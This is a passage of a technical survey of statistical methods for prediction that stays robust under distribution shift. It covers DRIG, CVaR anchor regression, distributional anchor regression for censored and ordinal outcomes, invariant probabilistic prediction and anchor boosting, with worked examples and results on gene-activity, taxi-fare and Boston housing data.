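DRIG's theorem requires S₀ ⪯ Sₑ for every e, so no linear combination of the noise terms can have a larger second moment in the reference environment than in any other. The condition is equivalent to E[Z₀Z₀ᵀ] ⪯ E[ZₑZₑᵀ], where Zₑ is the data vector in environment e, so a user can check it on the observed data. In a laboratory experiment, an untreated control group often works as the reference environment. A group of hospitals may not include a suitable one, since the hospital with the least variable drug doses may have the most variable patients.

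Without a reference environment, the environment with the smallest error can change with b, and the objective may not equal a worst-case error over any simple set. Shen and colleagues prove the guarantee under a weaker condition that allows several mildly disturbed environments, none of which dominates the others. In their simulation, 3,480 of 10,000 sets of three environments with no single reference met this condition. They also show that the objective always lies between the worst-case errors for two explicit sets, which are close together if the mildly disturbed environments are similar.

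*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement when there are two environments. Its penalty starts from the difference between the second-moment matrices of X in the two environments and replaces the negative eigenvalues of that difference with their absolute values. The penalty is therefore never negative, whichever environment is more variable.

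Their guarantee also needs no structural model. The objective equals the largest error over all distributions of X and Y whose second moments stay below a matrix computed from the two environments. This holds for any data with finite second moments, even if the entries of X are fixed nonlinear features such as splines, because the squared error of a linear rule depends only on second moments. But the set is also defined only by second moments, so to check whether it covers the new hospital, a user must guess that hospital's second moments directly, which is hard for spline features. With a structural model, the user could instead reason from the hospital's different dosing policy to a particular shift and check whether the set contains it.

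### How DRIG performs on real data

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG on measurements of gene activity in single human cells, from an experiment that perturbed one gene at a time. They predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The training data were 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with one of the ten genes perturbed. They tested on perturbations of other genes, keeping the 50 out of several hundred on which least squares, fitted to the unperturbed cells, did worst. DRIG's largest error over these 50 fell as γ rose, levelled off above about γ = 5, and was lower than that of anchor regression. Both did better than GroupDRO, which minimises the largest error over the training environments.

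Testing on the 50 worst cases for least squares favours any robust method. Berarducci and colleagues used the same experiment but tested on all 417 perturbations not used in training. With 12,605 training cells, least squares had a lower error than their estimator, a close relative of DRIG, in about 75 per cent of the test environments, though usually by little. When they cut the training data to 100 cells per environment, least squares had the lower error in only 23 per cent. Their estimator's larger gains came in a minority of environments. A user who cares about the typical new environment and has plenty of data may therefore be better off with least squares.

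Shen and colleagues also predicted heart rate two to three days after admission to intensive care. They trained on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and tested on 67 patients from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than anchor regression, which did not improve on least squares. The data had no valid reference environment, so this result is purely empirical, and it comes from a small test set from one hospital.

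### Rare shifts

The size of the anchor ellipsoid depends on the average squared shift, so covering a rare shift requires a large γ. Suppose one environment in ten has a shift of size s in some direction and the others have none. The average squared shift in that direction is s²/10, so γ must be at least 10 to cover the shift. The same γ multiplies the allowed squared shifts by 10 in every other direction, including those where the training shifts were common and small.

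Londschien replaces the average with a tail average. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, of a quantity at level α is its mean over the worst fraction α of cases. CVaR anchor regression minimises

Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μₑ²(b)),

where σₑ²(b) and μₑ(b) are again the residual variance and mean residual in environment e. At α = 1 this is ordinary anchor regression. The tail average also equals the maximum of Σₑ qₑ μₑ²(b) over all weights qₑ that sum to 1 and satisfy 0 ≤ qₑ ≤ wₑ/α. This is the same limit on the weights as in the bound for new mixtures of known environments, but here only the squared means receive new weights.

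The theorem is again an equality for every b. For each allowed set of weights q, let E_q[AAᵀ] be the second moment of the anchor under those weights. The objective equals the worst-case error over the union, across all allowed q, of the ellipsoids

{ v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E_q[AAᵀ] Mᵀ }.

For a single q, the largest error over the ellipsoid is the noise term plus γ Σₑ qₑ μₑ²(b), by the proof for ordinary anchor regression. The largest error over the union is therefore the maximum of this expression over q, which is the tail average. The union contains the anchor ellipsoid for γ and, since every allowed qₑ is at most wₑ/α, lies inside the one for γ/α.

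When α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, q can put all its weight on any one environment. The union is then the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives (the smallest convex set that contains them all), scaled by √γ. Any γ of at least 1 therefore covers every shift in the training data, however rare.

### A worked comparison

One of Londschien's examples has two predictors:

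X = δₑ + H + ε_X,  Y = H₁ + H₂ + ε_Y.

H and ε_X are two-dimensional with independent standard normal entries. In 90 per cent of the data the shift δₑ is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and ε_Y has variance 2. In the other 10 per cent the shift is (0, 3) or (0, −3), and ε_Y has variance 1. The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the first direction and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 in the second, so the anchor ellipsoid is a circle. Covering the rare shifts requires 0.9γ ≥ 9, so γ must be at least 10. At γ = 10 the circle has radius 3.

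With α = 0.1, the weights can move entirely to the rare environments, and γ = 1 is enough. The robustness set is a diamond with corners at the four training shifts. It covers shifts up to 3 in the second direction but only up to 1 in the first.

The table gives the errors of the fitted rules. For the rule b, the residual variance is (1 − b₁)² + b₁² + (1 − b₂)² + b₂² plus the variance of ε_Y. The squared mean residual is b₁² in the common environments and 9b₂² in the rare ones.

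| Method | b | Error in common environments | Error in rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.34, 0.34) | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | (0.18, 0.18) | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | (0.09, 0.09) | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | (0.41, 0.14) | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| GroupDRO | (0.34, 0.35) | 3.21 | 3.21 |

CVaR anchor regression has a smaller error than anchor regression with γ = 10 in both the common and the rare environments. With γ = 4, anchor regression matches it in the common environments but has a larger error in the rare ones. CVaR anchor regression gains by keeping more weight on the first predictor, which moves little in training, but this can also increase the error. For example, in a test environment with the shift (3, 0) and average noise, its error is 4.72, compared with 3.64 for anchor regression with γ = 10.

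### Why noisy environments gain no weight

GroupDRO barely differs from least squares in this example. The common environments have the largest error under least squares because their outcomes are noisier. No linear rule can reduce the noise in Y, but GroupDRO still gives these environments slightly more weight, which raises the error in the rare environments from 3.17 to 3.21.

V-REx, which adds the variance of the environments' errors to the average error, has the same difficulty. As the penalty on the variance grows, V-REx forces the errors to be equal. The best linear rule with equal errors here is the GroupDRO solution, so V-REx approaches that solution.

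CVaR anchor regression avoids this because the weights q apply only to the squared mean residuals. The residual variances keep their training weights, so a noisy environment gains no influence unless the rule is also wrong there on average. In another of Londschien's examples, one environment has very noisy predictors and another has a large shift. Minimising the tail average of the total errors does worse in this example than ordinary anchor regression because it puts more weight on the noisy environment.

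If the noise has the same covariance in every environment, CVaR anchor regression with γ = 1 has the same solutions as minimising the tail average of the total errors, which becomes GroupDRO as α goes to zero. The parameter γ sets the size of the shifts to guard against, so CVaR anchor regression can protect against shifts larger than those in training. Shen and colleagues point out that GroupDRO cannot do this because it has no such parameter. They also note that V-REx has no finite-radius guarantee.

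Like the ordinary anchor guarantee, the CVaR version needs only noise that is uncorrelated with the anchor. But when noise levels differ between environments, the guarantee applies to a test environment with the average noise level of the training data. An environment can therefore have a shift inside the robustness set and still have an error above the guaranteed value. In the example, the guaranteed value for γ = 1 and α = 0.1 is 3.35, but the error in the common environments is 3.45 because their outcome noise has variance 2, while the average is 1.9.

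### When the tail average helps

Londschien proves that minimizing the tail average (CVaR anchor regression) is the same as ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ if the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal. For normal shifts and α = 0.1, γ is multiplied by about 4.4. Ordinary anchor regression is preferable for elliptical shifts because it reaches the same population solution with less sampling variance.

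For other shifts, the benefit has to outweigh that extra variance. In simulations of three examples with non-elliptical shifts or a misspecified model, a smaller α lowered both the median and the 90th percentile of the error once there were at least 1,000 observations. Small environments need care because their mean residuals can be large by chance, which may lead the tail average to select them.

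When α is below 1, centring the data and adding a constant column no longer give the same intercept, so the user has to choose between them. Suppose there are no predictors, and Y is 0 in one environment, which has three quarters of the data, and 1 in the other. With α = 1/4, centring gives an intercept of 0.25, the overall mean, while adding a constant gives 0.5, which minimises the larger of the two mean residuals. Londschien's software adds the constant.

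### New York taxi fares

Londschien used the method to predict the logarithm of the total fare for yellow taxi trips in New York from distance, duration, time of day and other trip details. The anchor was the pickup zone. The training data were 6,033,360 trips from 261 zones in July 2019, and the test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the pandemic.

Londschien fitted linear models, boosted trees and neural networks with α set to 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and a range of values of γ. In each model class, lowering α and γ together reduced the average error over the worst 10 per cent of zones and changed the mean error little. The upper quantiles of the zone errors also fell, down to the worst fifth, so the improvement was not confined to a few extreme zones.

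The theorem covers only the linear models, so the results for trees and networks are empirical. The comparison matches models by their mean error in April 2020, which a user would not know when choosing α and γ. It shows that a better trade-off was available on these data, but not whether cross-validation on the July trips would have found it. The test data differ from the training data in period, so they are weaker evidence about performance in zones that contributed no training data.

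### What mean residuals miss

CVaR anchor regression reweights the mean residuals but uses no other information about the environments. With few environments, requiring equal mean residuals constrains the coefficients only weakly. Berarducci and colleagues examine a single binary anchor that labels two environments. The anchor penalty is then proportional to the squared difference between the two mean residuals, so as γ goes to infinity it imposes one linear equation on the coefficients, however many predictors there are.

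In their example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with causal coefficients (1, 0). One environment shifts X₁ and the other shifts X₂. Every point on a line through (1, 0) makes the mean residuals equal across the two environments. Anchor regression tends to the point on that line with the lowest training error, which is not (1, 0).

Second moments provide more equations. The estimates from causal regularisation, the method of Berarducci and colleagues, approach coefficients for which the average product of the residual with each predictor is the same in both environments. This condition gives one equation per predictor, and in the example the estimates do approach (1, 0). The solution is unique if the second moments of X differ between the environments in every direction. Likewise, Shen and colleagues show that DRIG can recover the causal coefficients from two environments, while anchor regression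 needs at least as many environments as predictors.

Both results assume that the shifts do not act on Y. In another example from Berarducci and colleagues, the causal coefficients are again (1, 0), but one environment also shifts Y, and the estimates approach roughly (0.44, −0.92). This is not necessarily a flaw for prediction, since X₂ carries information about the shift in Y that the causal rule does not use.

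Mean residuals also contain no information about how the size of the error varies within an environment. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* uses this variation and needs no anchor. Suppose Y = g₀(X) + ε, with ε independent of g₀(X). The mean squared error of g₀ is then the same at every predicted value. If some other rule g has larger errors where its predictions are high, its overall error will rise when such cases become more common. The method therefore creates synthetic environments by reweighting the training data according to g(X), and penalises changes in the error between them. With R = (Y − g(X))², the penalty is the average over thresholds s, drawn from the distribution of g(X), of

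( E[R · 1{g(X) ≤ s}] − E[R] · P(g(X) ≤ s) )².

The indicator 1{g(X) ≤ s} is 1 when the prediction is at most s and 0 otherwise. The expression is zero at every threshold s exactly when the mean squared error doesn't depend on the predicted value.

At a finite penalty weight, the objective can be written as a regularised worst case over reweightings of this kind, whether g is linear or nonlinear. These reweightings change the distribution of X but not that of Y given X, so they do not include a shift in the hidden confounder that alters the relation between X and Y. The penalty also has no effect when X and Y are jointly normal. The least-squares residual is then independent of X, so least squares has zero penalty even if its coefficients are far from the causal ones.

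With several environments, the method computes this penalty within each one and adds it to the DRIG objective. On the single-cell data, this combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings tested.

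## Choosing the loss: classes, censored outcomes and whole distributions

The guarantees above concern squared error, which makes sense only if a prediction can be subtracted from the outcome. Clinicians often grade a complication as mild, moderate or severe. Coding these grades as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the step from mild to moderate is as large as the step from moderate to severe, and a different coding gives a different fit.

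A survival time is censored if the patient is still alive when the study ends. After a 200-day study, the analyst knows only that this patient's survival time exceeds 200 days, so the residual is unknown. Recording the time as 200 days makes survival look shorter than it is. Squared error also scores only one predicted number per patient, so analysts cannot use it to check whether a model gives the right chance of, say, a hospital stay longer than ten days.

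*Distributional anchor regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2022) handles classes, censored outcomes and whole distributions by replacing squared error with the negative log-likelihood and the ordinary residual with a score residual. The anchor penalty then applies to many more types of outcome, but in general the training objective no longer equals a worst-case error.

### Transformation models

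The method uses transformation models, which describe the whole distribution of the outcome:

P(Y ≤ y | X = x) = F(h(y) − βᵀx).

The user chooses a distribution function F, such as the normal or the logistic. The data determine the coefficients β and the function h, which must increase with the outcome y. The transformed outcome h(y) follows F shifted by βᵀx.

Suppose the model for the three grades of complication uses the logistic function F(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and a single predictor x with β = 1, and the fit gives h(mild) = 0 and h(moderate) = 2. For a patient with x = 0, the probability of a mild complication is F(0) = 0.5, and that of a mild or moderate one is F(2) ≈ 0.88. Raising x to 1 subtracts 1 from both arguments of F.

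| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| x = 1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The values 0 and 2 are thresholds. The fit estimates them, so nobody has to decide in advance how far apart the grades are.

For a continuous outcome, h is a smooth curve. If F is normal and h is a straight line, the model is ordinary linear regression with normal errors, and

h(y) − βᵀx = (y − b₀ − bᵀx)/σ.

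A curved h lets the model fit skewed outcomes such as house prices. The predictors only shift the distribution on the scale of h, but they can change its mean, spread and skewness on the original scale.

The likelihood handles incomplete observations directly. An exact outcome contributes its probability density. A patient who was alive at 200 days contributes the probability of surviving beyond 200 days, and a patient with a moderate complication contributes the probability of that grade.

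### The score residual

To define a residual for any of these observations, we subtract an extra intercept α from h(y) − βᵀx and differentiate the observation's log-likelihood ℓ with respect to α at α = 0. The derivative is the score residual s. It is positive when a higher intercept would fit the observation better, which means that the outcome was higher than the model predicted.

In the normal linear model, let u = (y − b₀ − bᵀx)/σ. The log-likelihood with the extra intercept α is −(u − α)²/2 plus terms that don't depend on α. Its derivative at α = 0 is u, so the score residual is the ordinary residual divided by σ.

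Cox regression, the standard model for survival times, describes the hazard, which is the death rate at time y among patients still alive. The hazard is

λ(y | x) = λ₀(y) exp(βᵀx).

Let Λ(y | x) be the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up from time 0 to y. The probability of dying by time y is 1 − exp(−Λ(y | x)). This is a transformation model with F(u) = 1 − exp(−eᵘ), in which log Λ(y | x) takes the place of h(y) − βᵀx. Let δ be 1 if the patient died at time y and 0 if observation stopped then. The log-likelihood is

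ℓ = δ log λ(y | x) − Λ(y | x).

Subtracting α from log Λ multiplies both the hazard and the cumulative hazard by e^(−α). The log-likelihood becomes δ(log λ − α) − e^(−α)Λ, and its derivative at α = 0 is

s = Λ(y | x) − δ.

The score residual is the negative of the martingale residual from survival analysis, which is the observed number of deaths (0 or 1) minus the number expected under the model by that time. The sign does not matter here because squaring in the anchor penalty removes it. A patient who dies when Λ has reached 0.3 has a score residual of −0.7, and one who is still alive at Λ = 1.2 has a residual of 1.2. The score residuals for a hospital sum to its expected deaths minus its observed deaths.

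For ordered grades with a logistic F, the derivative simplifies to the predicted probability of a grade lower than the one observed minus that of a higher grade. In the example, a patient with x = 0 has a score residual of −0.5 if the complication is mild, 0.38 if it is moderate and 0.88 if it is severe. These values average to zero when weighted by the predicted probabilities of the grades. A hospital where complications are worse than predicted therefore has a positive mean score residual.

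### The distributional anchor loss

Kook and colleagues minimise

E[−ℓ] + ξ E[(Πs)²],

where Πs is the part of the score residual that a linear regression on the anchor predicts, and ξ, which is at least zero, sets the weight of the penalty. At ξ = 0 this is ordinary maximum likelihood.

For the normal linear model, the loss reduces to the linear anchor objective. Let r be the ordinary residual, so that s = r/σ. Up to a constant, the loss is then

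log σ + (E[r²] + 2ξ E[(Πr)²]) / (2σ²).

When ξ = (γ − 1)/2, the numerator is the linear anchor objective, so the coefficients are the same as those of linear anchor regression for any σ.

In this model, the distributional loss also equals the largest expected negative log-likelihood over the robustness set. For fixed b and σ, the expected negative log-likelihood under a shift is log σ plus the mean squared error divided by 2σ², up to the same constant. By the linear theorem, the largest mean squared error over that set is exactly the numerator above.

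If the fit also estimates σ, the best σ² equals the linear anchor objective, which is the worst-case squared error. In the first worked example, maximum likelihood gives b = 0.5 and a predicted variance of 1.5, but its mean squared error at a shift of squared size 9 is 3.5. With ξ = 4 (γ = 9), the fit gives b = 0.1 and a predicted variance of 1.9, which equals its mean squared error at that shift. Its negative log-likelihood there, without the constant term, is 0.82, compared with 1.37 for maximum likelihood. On the training data it is slightly worse, at 0.80 compared with 0.70.

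The penalty has thus changed the coefficient and widened the predicted distribution. Either change can improve the log-likelihood on shifted data, and only checking the point predictions separately can distinguish the two effects.

### Why the equality fails for other likelihoods

The proof for the linear case relies on expanding the squared residual. Most log-likelihoods are not quadratic, so the same expansion is not available even if the shift enters h(y) − βᵀx linearly.

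A small survival example shows the consequences. Let A be −1 or 1 with equal probability, let X = A, and let survival times be exponential with mean 1 whatever the value of X. Consider a rule that wrongly predicts a hazard of exp(X/2). Its log-likelihood for a death at time y is x/2 − y exp(x/2), so its expected loss at A = a is

exp(a/2) − a/2.

Averaged over the training data, this is 1.13. The mean score residual at A = a is exp(a/2) − 1, which is 0.65 in one environment and −0.39 in the other. With ξ = 4, the objective is

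1.13 + 4 × (0.65² + 0.39²)/2 ≈ 2.28.

In the linear theorem, the matching value γ = 9 covers shifts to A = 3 and A = −3. This rule's loss is 2.98 at A = 3 and 1.72 at A = −3, so the objective neither equals nor bounds the larger loss. The two losses differ because the loss grows exponentially when the hazard is overestimated but only linearly when it is underestimated.

The problem is worse for random shifts. The linear theorem covers any random shift whose mean square is small enough, but here limiting the mean square does not limit the expected loss. For example, a shift that equals M with probability 9/M² and is otherwise zero has a mean square of 9 for every M, but the expected loss grows without limit as M increases.

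Logistic loss grows only linearly with a large shift, whereas γ grows with the square of the shift to be covered. For a fixed rule whose mean score residuals are not zero, the objective therefore overstates the loss at that shift once the shift is large enough.

Dependence between the noise and the anchor also matters more when the loss is not squared error. Londschien needed only zero correlation between them, because squared error depends only on first and second moments. Other likelihoods depend on the full distribution of the noise, so a change in its skewness or spread between environments can alter the loss even when the correlation is zero.

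Other exact formulas for the worst case also rely on squared error. *Worst-risk minimization in generalized structural equation models* (2023) expresses the largest mean squared error over a set of shifts as a weighted combination of the mean squared errors in an undisturbed environment and several disturbed ones, in the same form as DRIG's objective. The coefficients have an explicit solution because these errors are quadratic.

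### What remains: the mean score residual

Kook and colleagues prove a version of Bühlmann's result on residual-mean invariance. As ξ goes to infinity, the mean score residual stays constant under every intervention that sets the anchor to a fixed value. This holds under the same conditions, including that the mean score residual is linear in the anchor. For environment labels, the result again covers only the levels seen in training.

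For Cox regression with hospitals as the anchor, this means that the expected number of deaths matches the observed number in each hospital. A model can meet this condition and still underestimate the risk for some patients and overestimate it for others. The proposition covers only the mean of the score residuals, whereas in a linear system their entire distribution stays the same.

The penalty also loses its link to causal effects. Suppose the anchor is a valid instrument and there is one predictor. In linear regression, zero correlation between anchor and residual means

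Cov(A, Y) = b Cov(A, X),

which determines b. In a model with a normal F and exact outcomes, the corresponding condition is

Cov(A, h(Y)) = β Cov(A, X).

Here h is also unknown, and a different h gives a different β. Maximizing the likelihood over the possible pairs selects the one that best fits the training data, which are confounded. Kook and colleagues state that transformation models with an anchor penalty do not identify the causal coefficient in general, and in their simulations the estimate moves away from the true value as ξ rises.

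Kook and colleagues suggest using the same construction with other models. To fit the classical Cox model, they would replace the likelihood with Cox's partial likelihood, which leaves the baseline hazard λ₀ unspecified, and keep the martingale residual in the penalty. For generalised linear models, such as logistic and Poisson regression, they suggest deviance residuals, which measure each observation's contribution to the lack of fit. Any replacement residual must have mean zero and a positive definite covariance matrix. They give no worst-case guarantee or experiment to support these proposals.

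Computation is also harder for some outcomes. With exact observations and a normal F, the penalty is convex, so a standard solver can find the best fit. For the ordinal and censored logistic models, Kook and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find it.

### Boston house prices

Kook and colleagues tested the loss on median house prices in 506 census tracts in and around Boston. The predictors included the crime rate, the average number of rooms and the concentration of nitric oxide, and the anchor was the town. They left out one town at a time, fitted the model to the other 91 and computed the negative log-likelihood on the town left out. Prices in the data are capped at $50,000, so a recorded price of $50,000 is censored.

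They compared four models. The first was normal linear regression. The second and third allowed a curved h, one with a normal F and the other with a logistic F, and treated every price as exact. The fourth was the logistic model with the high prices treated as censored.

In every model, the hardest places to predict were Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End, all in central Boston. The penalty improved predictions for these three up to a certain strength but worsened them for most other towns. In the normal linear model, ξ = 1 and ξ = 10 already reduced the largest losses noticeably with little increase elsewhere, while stronger penalties gradually raised the average loss.

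The three Beacon Hill tracts all had recorded prices of $50,000. With ξ = 10, each model predicted a flatter distribution for them, with more probability above $50,000. Modelling the censoring also helped with the three difficult places, and the penalty then added slightly less improvement than it did in the normal linear model or the curved model with a normal F. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore have come from correcting a likelihood that mishandled the highest prices.

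The flatter predictions match the normal linear model, where a larger ξ raises the predicted variance. A higher variance helps where the model is badly wrong and slightly hurts everywhere else. The results across the towns show this pattern, so they do not establish that the penalty led to more stable estimated relations between the predictors and price.

The towns also had only about five or six tracts each on average. Londschien's finite-sample limit for linear anchor regression applies to the normal linear model here. If the towns were of equal size, setting ξ = 10, which corresponds to a nominal γ of 21, would have the effect of a γ of about 4.5.

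All estimated coefficients shrank towards zero as ξ increased. Kook and colleagues interpret this as a sign that town is a weak instrument, one that hardly affects the predictors. The shrinkage has another possible cause in the models with a normal F and exact prices. With many more towns than coefficients, no useful rule can bring every town's mean residual to zero. A very large ξ then favours making h and β small together, which shrinks the score residuals and flattens the predicted distribution. The coefficients on the scale of h can therefore tend to zero even if town is a strong instrument.

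### Simulations

The four simulation designs differ in outcome type and in how the anchor acts. The first two come from Bühlmann's work on nonlinear anchor regression and use 300 training observations. The other two use 1,000 and have a valid instrument that is −1 or 1 in training. Each test set has 2,000 observations.

| Outcome | Change at test time | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, linear in X, with an anchor that also affects Y | Variance of the anchors raised from 1 to 10 | Lower loss at every quantile, most at the highest |
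| Continuous, with steps in the effect of X | Means of the anchors moved from 0 to about 10 | Much lower loss at every quantile |
| Skewed and continuous | Anchor set to 3.6 | Lower loss as ξ rises |
| Ordered classes (4, 6 or 10) | Anchor set to 1, 1.8 or 3 | Depends on the size of the shift relative to training |

In the first two designs, Kook and colleagues set ξ to 6, which corresponds to γ = 13. In the design with steps, which favours extrapolation, a linear anchor model that ignored the steps did only slightly worse than the flexible one.

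Kook and colleagues also fitted a normal linear model to the skewed outcome, although the data violated the model's assumptions. With ξ = 7, it had lower losses than the correctly specified model on the harder half of the test observations, except the very hardest, and higher losses on the easier half. Choosing the right family of distributions for the training data therefore did not guarantee better predictions under a large shift.

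With ordered classes, the penalty sometimes made predictions worse. The anchor's effect on X was 0.5, 1 or 2. A larger ξ improved the predictions when the effect was 0.5 and the test data had A = 1.8 or A = 3, but worsened them when the effect was 2 and the test data had A = 1. Half of the training data also had A = 1, so there was no new shift to guard against, and the penalty only removed useful information about the hidden confounder.

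The gain also shrank when a stronger anchor had already made the training data varied. Kook and colleagues also warn that, with ordered classes, a very large shift can push almost every outcome into the lowest or highest class. This problem is most serious when there are only two classes.

### Quantiles

Instead of a bound for shifts of a limited size, one can ask whether some prediction does equally well however far an intervention moves X. Henzi, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction*, study this question for losses other than squared error. Their first result assumes additive noise:

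Y = f₀(X) + ε.

The noise ε may be correlated with X in training because of a hidden confounder, but an intervention on X leaves ε unchanged.

Quantile regression predicts a value that the outcome falls below with a chosen probability τ. Its loss is τ per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ per unit when it is too high. Suppose the τ-quantile of ε is zero. The loss of f₀ then depends only on ε, so it is the same under every intervention on X. No other function has a smaller worst-case loss, because an intervention can fix X at any value x, and f₀(x) is the best prediction there.

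The result extends to any loss that depends only on Y minus the prediction, provided the quantity the loss targets is zero for ε. It supports using the causal function f₀ when interventions on X can be arbitrarily large. It does not show how to recover f₀ from quantile residuals with an anchor penalty, or how well a penalised quantile regression would do under moderate shifts.

### When no probabilistic prediction is equally good everywhere

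Predicting a whole distribution is harder. Henzi and colleagues evaluate such predictions with strictly proper scoring rules, losses whose expected value is lowest only for the true distribution. The best known is the log score, which is the negative log-likelihood. They consider the model

Y = μ(X₁) + σ(X₂) ε,

where ε is standard normal and may depend on X in training. The natural target is the causal prediction, the distribution that Y would have if an intervention set X to x. Here it is normal with mean μ(x₁) and standard deviation σ(x₂).

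They prove that if μ can take any value, σ can take any positive value, and interventions can set X to any point, then no strictly proper scoring rule gives the causal prediction the same expected score under every intervention.

1. Setting X to suitable values produces every normal distribution, and the causal prediction is correct each time. Suppose its expected score were always some constant c.

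2. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance 2 can be generated in two stages: draw m from a standard normal, then draw Y from a normal with mean m and variance 1.

3. For each m, the correct prediction in the second stage has expected score c. Predicting the distribution with variance 2 instead must do worse, because the rule is strictly proper.

4. Averaged over m, the prediction with variance 2 therefore has an expected score above c. But Y does follow that distribution overall, so the score should have been exactly c.

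The causal prediction can still have a constant score if the interventions are restricted. Under the log score, its loss is log σ(X) plus a term that depends only on ε. Its expected loss is therefore constant across interventions exactly when the mean of log σ(X) is constant, with or without hidden confounding. If σ(X) = exp(gᵀX) for some vector g, this holds for any intervention that leaves the mean of gᵀX unchanged.

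Suppose a drug's dose affects only the average outcome, while a patient's age also affects the outcome's spread, with a coefficient of 0.03 per year. Changing the dose then leaves the expected log score of the causal prediction unchanged, but moving to a hospital where patients are ten years older raises it by 0.3. To use the result, an analyst has to know which predictors affect the spread.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the squared distance between the predicted distribution function and a step function at the observed outcome. For the causal prediction, it equals σ(X) times a term in ε, so its average also depends on how X and ε are related, which the analyst seldom knows. A scale-invariant version, the SCRPS, avoids this dependence and is constant under the same condition as the log score.

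A prediction with a constant score may not be the best one, since other predictions may have constant and lower scores. For a normal model with a linear mean and a log-linear standard deviation, Henzi and colleagues show that the causal prediction has the lowest constant log score under additional conditions. One sufficient condition is the absence of hidden confounding.

Invariant probabilistic prediction (IPP) is V-REx with a scoring rule in place of squared error and a weight λ on the variance of the environments' scores. λ is chosen using a statistical test of whether the scores differ between environments. IPP provably recovers the parameters as the sample grows, if the model is correct and identifiable. However, environments with noisier outcomes can distort the fit, as they can in V-REx.

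In a simulation with five predictors, six training environments and hidden confounding, maximum likelihood predicted best when the test data resembled the training data. Over a range of changes to the mean, variance and correlation of the predictors, IPP had the lower maximum loss. Setting λ too large made the parameter estimates worse.

Henzi and colleagues also compared IPP with distributional anchor regression on the single-cell data that Shen and colleagues used for DRIG. The test environments were the 50 perturbations that differed most from the training data. IPP had the smallest losses, especially in the worst environments, and its losses varied least between environments. Its predicted means also had lower squared errors than those of anchor regression and DRIG. The normal version of IPP did better when fitted with the log score than with the SCRPS, even when evaluated by the SCRPS.

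This comparison does not isolate the effect of the two penalties, because the models also differed. IPP allowed the predictors to affect the mean and the spread separately, while the transformation model allowed them only to shift the outcome on the scale of h. The training data differed too. Henzi and colleagues had to omit the unperturbed cells when fitting distributional anchor regression because the optimisation failed on large data sets, but IPP kept a similar advantage when they fitted it without those cells.

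## Fitting boosted trees and forests with an anchor penalty

Analysts often predict from hospital records with ensembles of decision trees, which find thresholds and interactions that the analyst hasn't specified. The anchor penalty can be added to these ensembles, but it complicates the fitting. An ordinary regression tree sorts patients into leaves and predicts the average outcome in each leaf, so each leaf's value can be computed separately. The penalty, however, depends on the mean residual of each hospital, whose patients are spread over many leaves, so the best value for one leaf depends on the values of the others.

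### Anchor boosting

Gradient boosting builds a predictor from many small corrections. In each round, it computes how each observation's prediction should change to lower the loss. It then fits a simple model, the base learner, to these changes and adds a fraction of the fitted model to the predictor. With squared error, the desired change is the residual, so each round fits the error left by earlier rounds.

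Bühlmann's anchor boosting changes only the target of each round.

1. Start with f = 0.

2. Compute the residuals r = Y − f(X) and, from them, the pseudo-response r + (γ − 1)Πr. Up to a constant factor this is the negative gradient of the anchor objective. If the anchors are environment labels, an observation in environment e gets its own residual plus (γ − 1) times the mean residual of e.

3. Fit the base learner to the pseudo-response, using X alone.

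4. Add ν times the fitted function to f. The default for ν, the learning rate, is 0.1.

5. Return to step 2 until a stopping rule applies.

If γ = 7 and a hospital's mean residual is 0.5, a patient there with a residual of 1 has a pseudo-response of 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4, and one with a residual of −1 has a pseudo-response of 2. The second patient's prediction is already too high, but the algorithm adjusts it upward because the hospital's predictions are too low on average. It can do this only to the extent that X distinguishes this hospital's patients from the rest.

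Any regression method can serve as the base learner. Bühlmann tried two: a random forest, which averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data, and a linear model followed by a forest fitted to its residuals.

### When to stop

If boosting runs long enough with a flexible base learner and a moderate γ, the predictor fits every training outcome exactly. All residuals are then zero, so the anchor penalty is zero for any γ. Early stopping matters even more than in ordinary boosting, because the predictor now fits the noise and the penalty no longer affects it.

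Bühlmann notes that this convergence to a perfect fit need not happen when γ is large, because the pseudo-response magnifies the mean residuals and each round can overshoot. For forests, he found two simple stopping rules workable. The first stops at the round with the lowest anchor objective on the training data. The second continues past that round to the last one where the objective is within 10 per cent of the minimum.

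A third rule has a better justification. Let W = I + (√γ − 1)Π, the transformation used to compute linear anchor regression, so that the objective is the mean square of W(Y − f(X)). Because the transformed prediction Wf(X) depends only on X and A, no f can bring the expected objective below the error of the best prediction of WY from X and A. Bühlmann suggests estimating that error with any well-tuned method and not letting the boosting objective fall below the estimate. He proposed this rule but used the two simple ones in his simulations.

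### Simulations with weak and strong shifts

The simulations had 300 training observations, 2,000 test observations, 100 repetitions and a fixed γ of 7. Two independent standard normal anchors and a hidden confounder feed into ten predictors:

Xⱼ = A₁ + A₂ + 2H + noise,  Y = f(X₂, X₃) − 2A₁ + 3H + noise.

The function f consists of two downward steps in one design and of the same steps plus X₂ + X₃ in the other. At test time, each anchor has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.2 under the moderate shift, and a mean of 10 under the strong shift.

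The table shows how much anchor boosting with the second stopping rule reduced the absolute prediction error, compared with the same base learner without the penalty. A minus sign means the error rose.

| Effect of X | Shift | Base learner | Median error | 80th percentile | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | moderate | forest | 23.2% | 22.3% | 16.7% |
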